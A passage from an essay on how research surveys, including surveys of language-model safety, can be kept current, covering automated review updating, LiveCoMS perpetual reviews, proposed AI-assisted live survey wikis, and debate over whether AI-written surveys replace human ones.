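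The method also leaves contradictions out of the text until a person decides which source to believe. That is sensible, but a result that overturns an earlier one is often the most important news for a survey. Martin and Van Durme didn't test the human review. Their method might also miss part of the cascade that survey authors in Fok and colleagues' study described. No new paper on jailbreaks will contradict the sentence "this survey covers 390 papers", so that sentence would stay even after the count was out of date.

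Automation is more advanced for medical reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a system that repeated and updated the main analyses of 12 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes summaries of medical evidence. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two people then reviewed every discrepancy. The new data made results statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

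A systematic medical review covers a narrow question, and its rules for which studies count are set in advance, so a machine can reapply them. There is no agreed rule for what belongs in a survey of alignment, and updating one may require new headings as well as new entries.

### Reviews designed for revision

Before chatbots could write surveys, Mobley and Zuckerman (2015), in *A proposal for regularly updated review/survey articles*, proposed "perpetual reviews", which authors would revise regularly and journals would publish in numbered versions. Every version would stay available so that a citation could point to the exact text. A review that went more than a year without an update would count as an ordinary review until its authors resumed updating it. This rule would have helped readers of the safety surveys that advertise continual updates.

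The proposal led to perpetual reviews at the *Living Journal of Computational Molecular Science* (LiveCoMS), which publishes work on simulating molecules. Mobley became the lead editor for these reviews. Authors keep their text on GitHub and can change it at any time. Once they have changed enough, they submit it for another round of peer review, and it comes out as a new publication. Mobley's *LiveCoMS "Perpetual Reviews"* recommends doing this at least every 24 months.

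The arrangement addresses the lack of credit for updates. On arXiv, an update to an old survey is only a new version of the same paper, while at LiveCoMS it is a new item on the authors' publication lists. According to LiveCoMS's *Paper Writing as Code Development*, outsiders who make significant contributions through GitHub may also become authors on the next version. That is fairer than the usual acknowledgement, but the author list then changes and citations have to reflect the change.

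LiveCoMS's *Perpetual Reviews*, a page of instructions for authors, also asks referees whether a review properly covers the last 6 to 12 months of research. Its model is a review by Mobley and others that began in an ordinary journal and moved to GitHub for regular updates. LiveCoMS's archive has an issue for each year from 2020 to 2023, so the journal kept publishing after its launch. The real test of the idea is how many authors came back to write a second version, and the issues don't show that.

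Two years between reviewed versions may suit molecular simulation. It is too long for language-model safety, given how fast submissions on AI are growing.

Lin and colleagues propose a faster kind of survey, which they call Dynamic Live Surveys. Someone would start a wiki on a subject by setting its scope, main questions and essential papers. An AI agent would monitor arXiv, conferences and benchmark results, and add summaries of new work within hours. Experts would correct the categories, compare methods and settle conflicting interpretations. The site would record who made each change and when, as GitHub does. People who disagreed about the categories could develop a separate branch, which the community would review before voting on whether to merge it. Every three or six months, the site would save a permanent, citable copy with contributors as co-authors.

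This divides the work sensibly, and the saved copies would solve most of the problems with citing a changing page. The weak point is the supply of experts. Checking an agent's daily additions is steady, unglamorous work, and badges or a place in a long author list may not attract people who can do it. Voting also suits facts better than categories, since there can be two good ways to categorise the same field. If the organisers posted the saved copies as arXiv versions, arXiv's daily emails would announce only the first five.

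Automatic feeds of new papers, systems that draft summaries, and Martin and Van Durme's method of proposing changes all exist separately, but nobody seems to have combined them into one system for keeping a survey up to date. The missing part is a group of people who have agreed to review the proposed changes for several years.

### Whether people still need surveys

In *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure*, Nazarovets and Suchikova (2026) think AI can easily replace descriptive reviews, which summarise what exists, but not reflexive reviews, which interpret it and suggest where a field should go. They add that frequent updates won't keep a review that only describes from being replaced. Maintaining such a review may therefore be pointless if a researcher can order a survey on any subject for the price of a paperback.

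They date arXiv's rule on surveys to late 2024, a year too early, but such mistakes don't undermine their case for experts, which depends on judgement. They think judgement comes from taking part in a research community. That may be too confident. The comparisons they cite for AI's weak interpretation are from 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' test, SurveyForge with a 2026 model averaged 3.2 out of 4 for offering a perspective beyond earlier surveys, where 3 meant a clear and consequential one. The same model wrote and judged the surveys, so the score may be too high, but it is still hard to reconcile with rating AI's chances as simply "low".

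Aaron Tay, a librarian, makes a different objection in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?* He thinks even descriptive reviews are harder than they look, because somebody has to find the papers first. Tay's library tested an AI search tool called Undermind against published systematic reviews. Undermind's searches took around eight minutes each and found only about 30–80% of the studies in those reviews. This part of the argument is already weakening. Tay notes that another tool, Elicit, reported finding 85% in February 2026, and the Cochrane experiment found more studies than the original authors had.

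Tay's second point, which has held up better, is that the searches that disappointed users were mostly broad ones that crossed disciplines, where researchers use different words for related ideas. The tools stayed close to established terms and missed smaller lines of work. Röttger and colleagues found the same problem in safety research, where a search for "safety" missed datasets on social bias. A student who doesn't know both literatures can't tell that anything is missing, let alone supply the missing terms as an expert could.

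Tay also worries about the training of students, who learn to judge research partly by writing reviews, because it makes them decide what to include and notice what nobody has studied. This is a good reason for students to keep writing surveys, though it doesn't give other people a reason to read them.

A better reason to maintain a published survey is that many people read the same one. Nazarovets and Suchikova point out that reviews help a field agree on its terms. Two researchers who each request a private survey may get different categories for the same attacks, and neither can assume that the other has read about a particular paper. Critics can also direct their corrections to a single text when the survey is shared.

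AI search probably puts the most pressure on the longest GitHub lists, since a good search tool can produce a newer table of titles on request. A short list with a named researcher's comments is harder to replace, because readers want to know what that person thinks.
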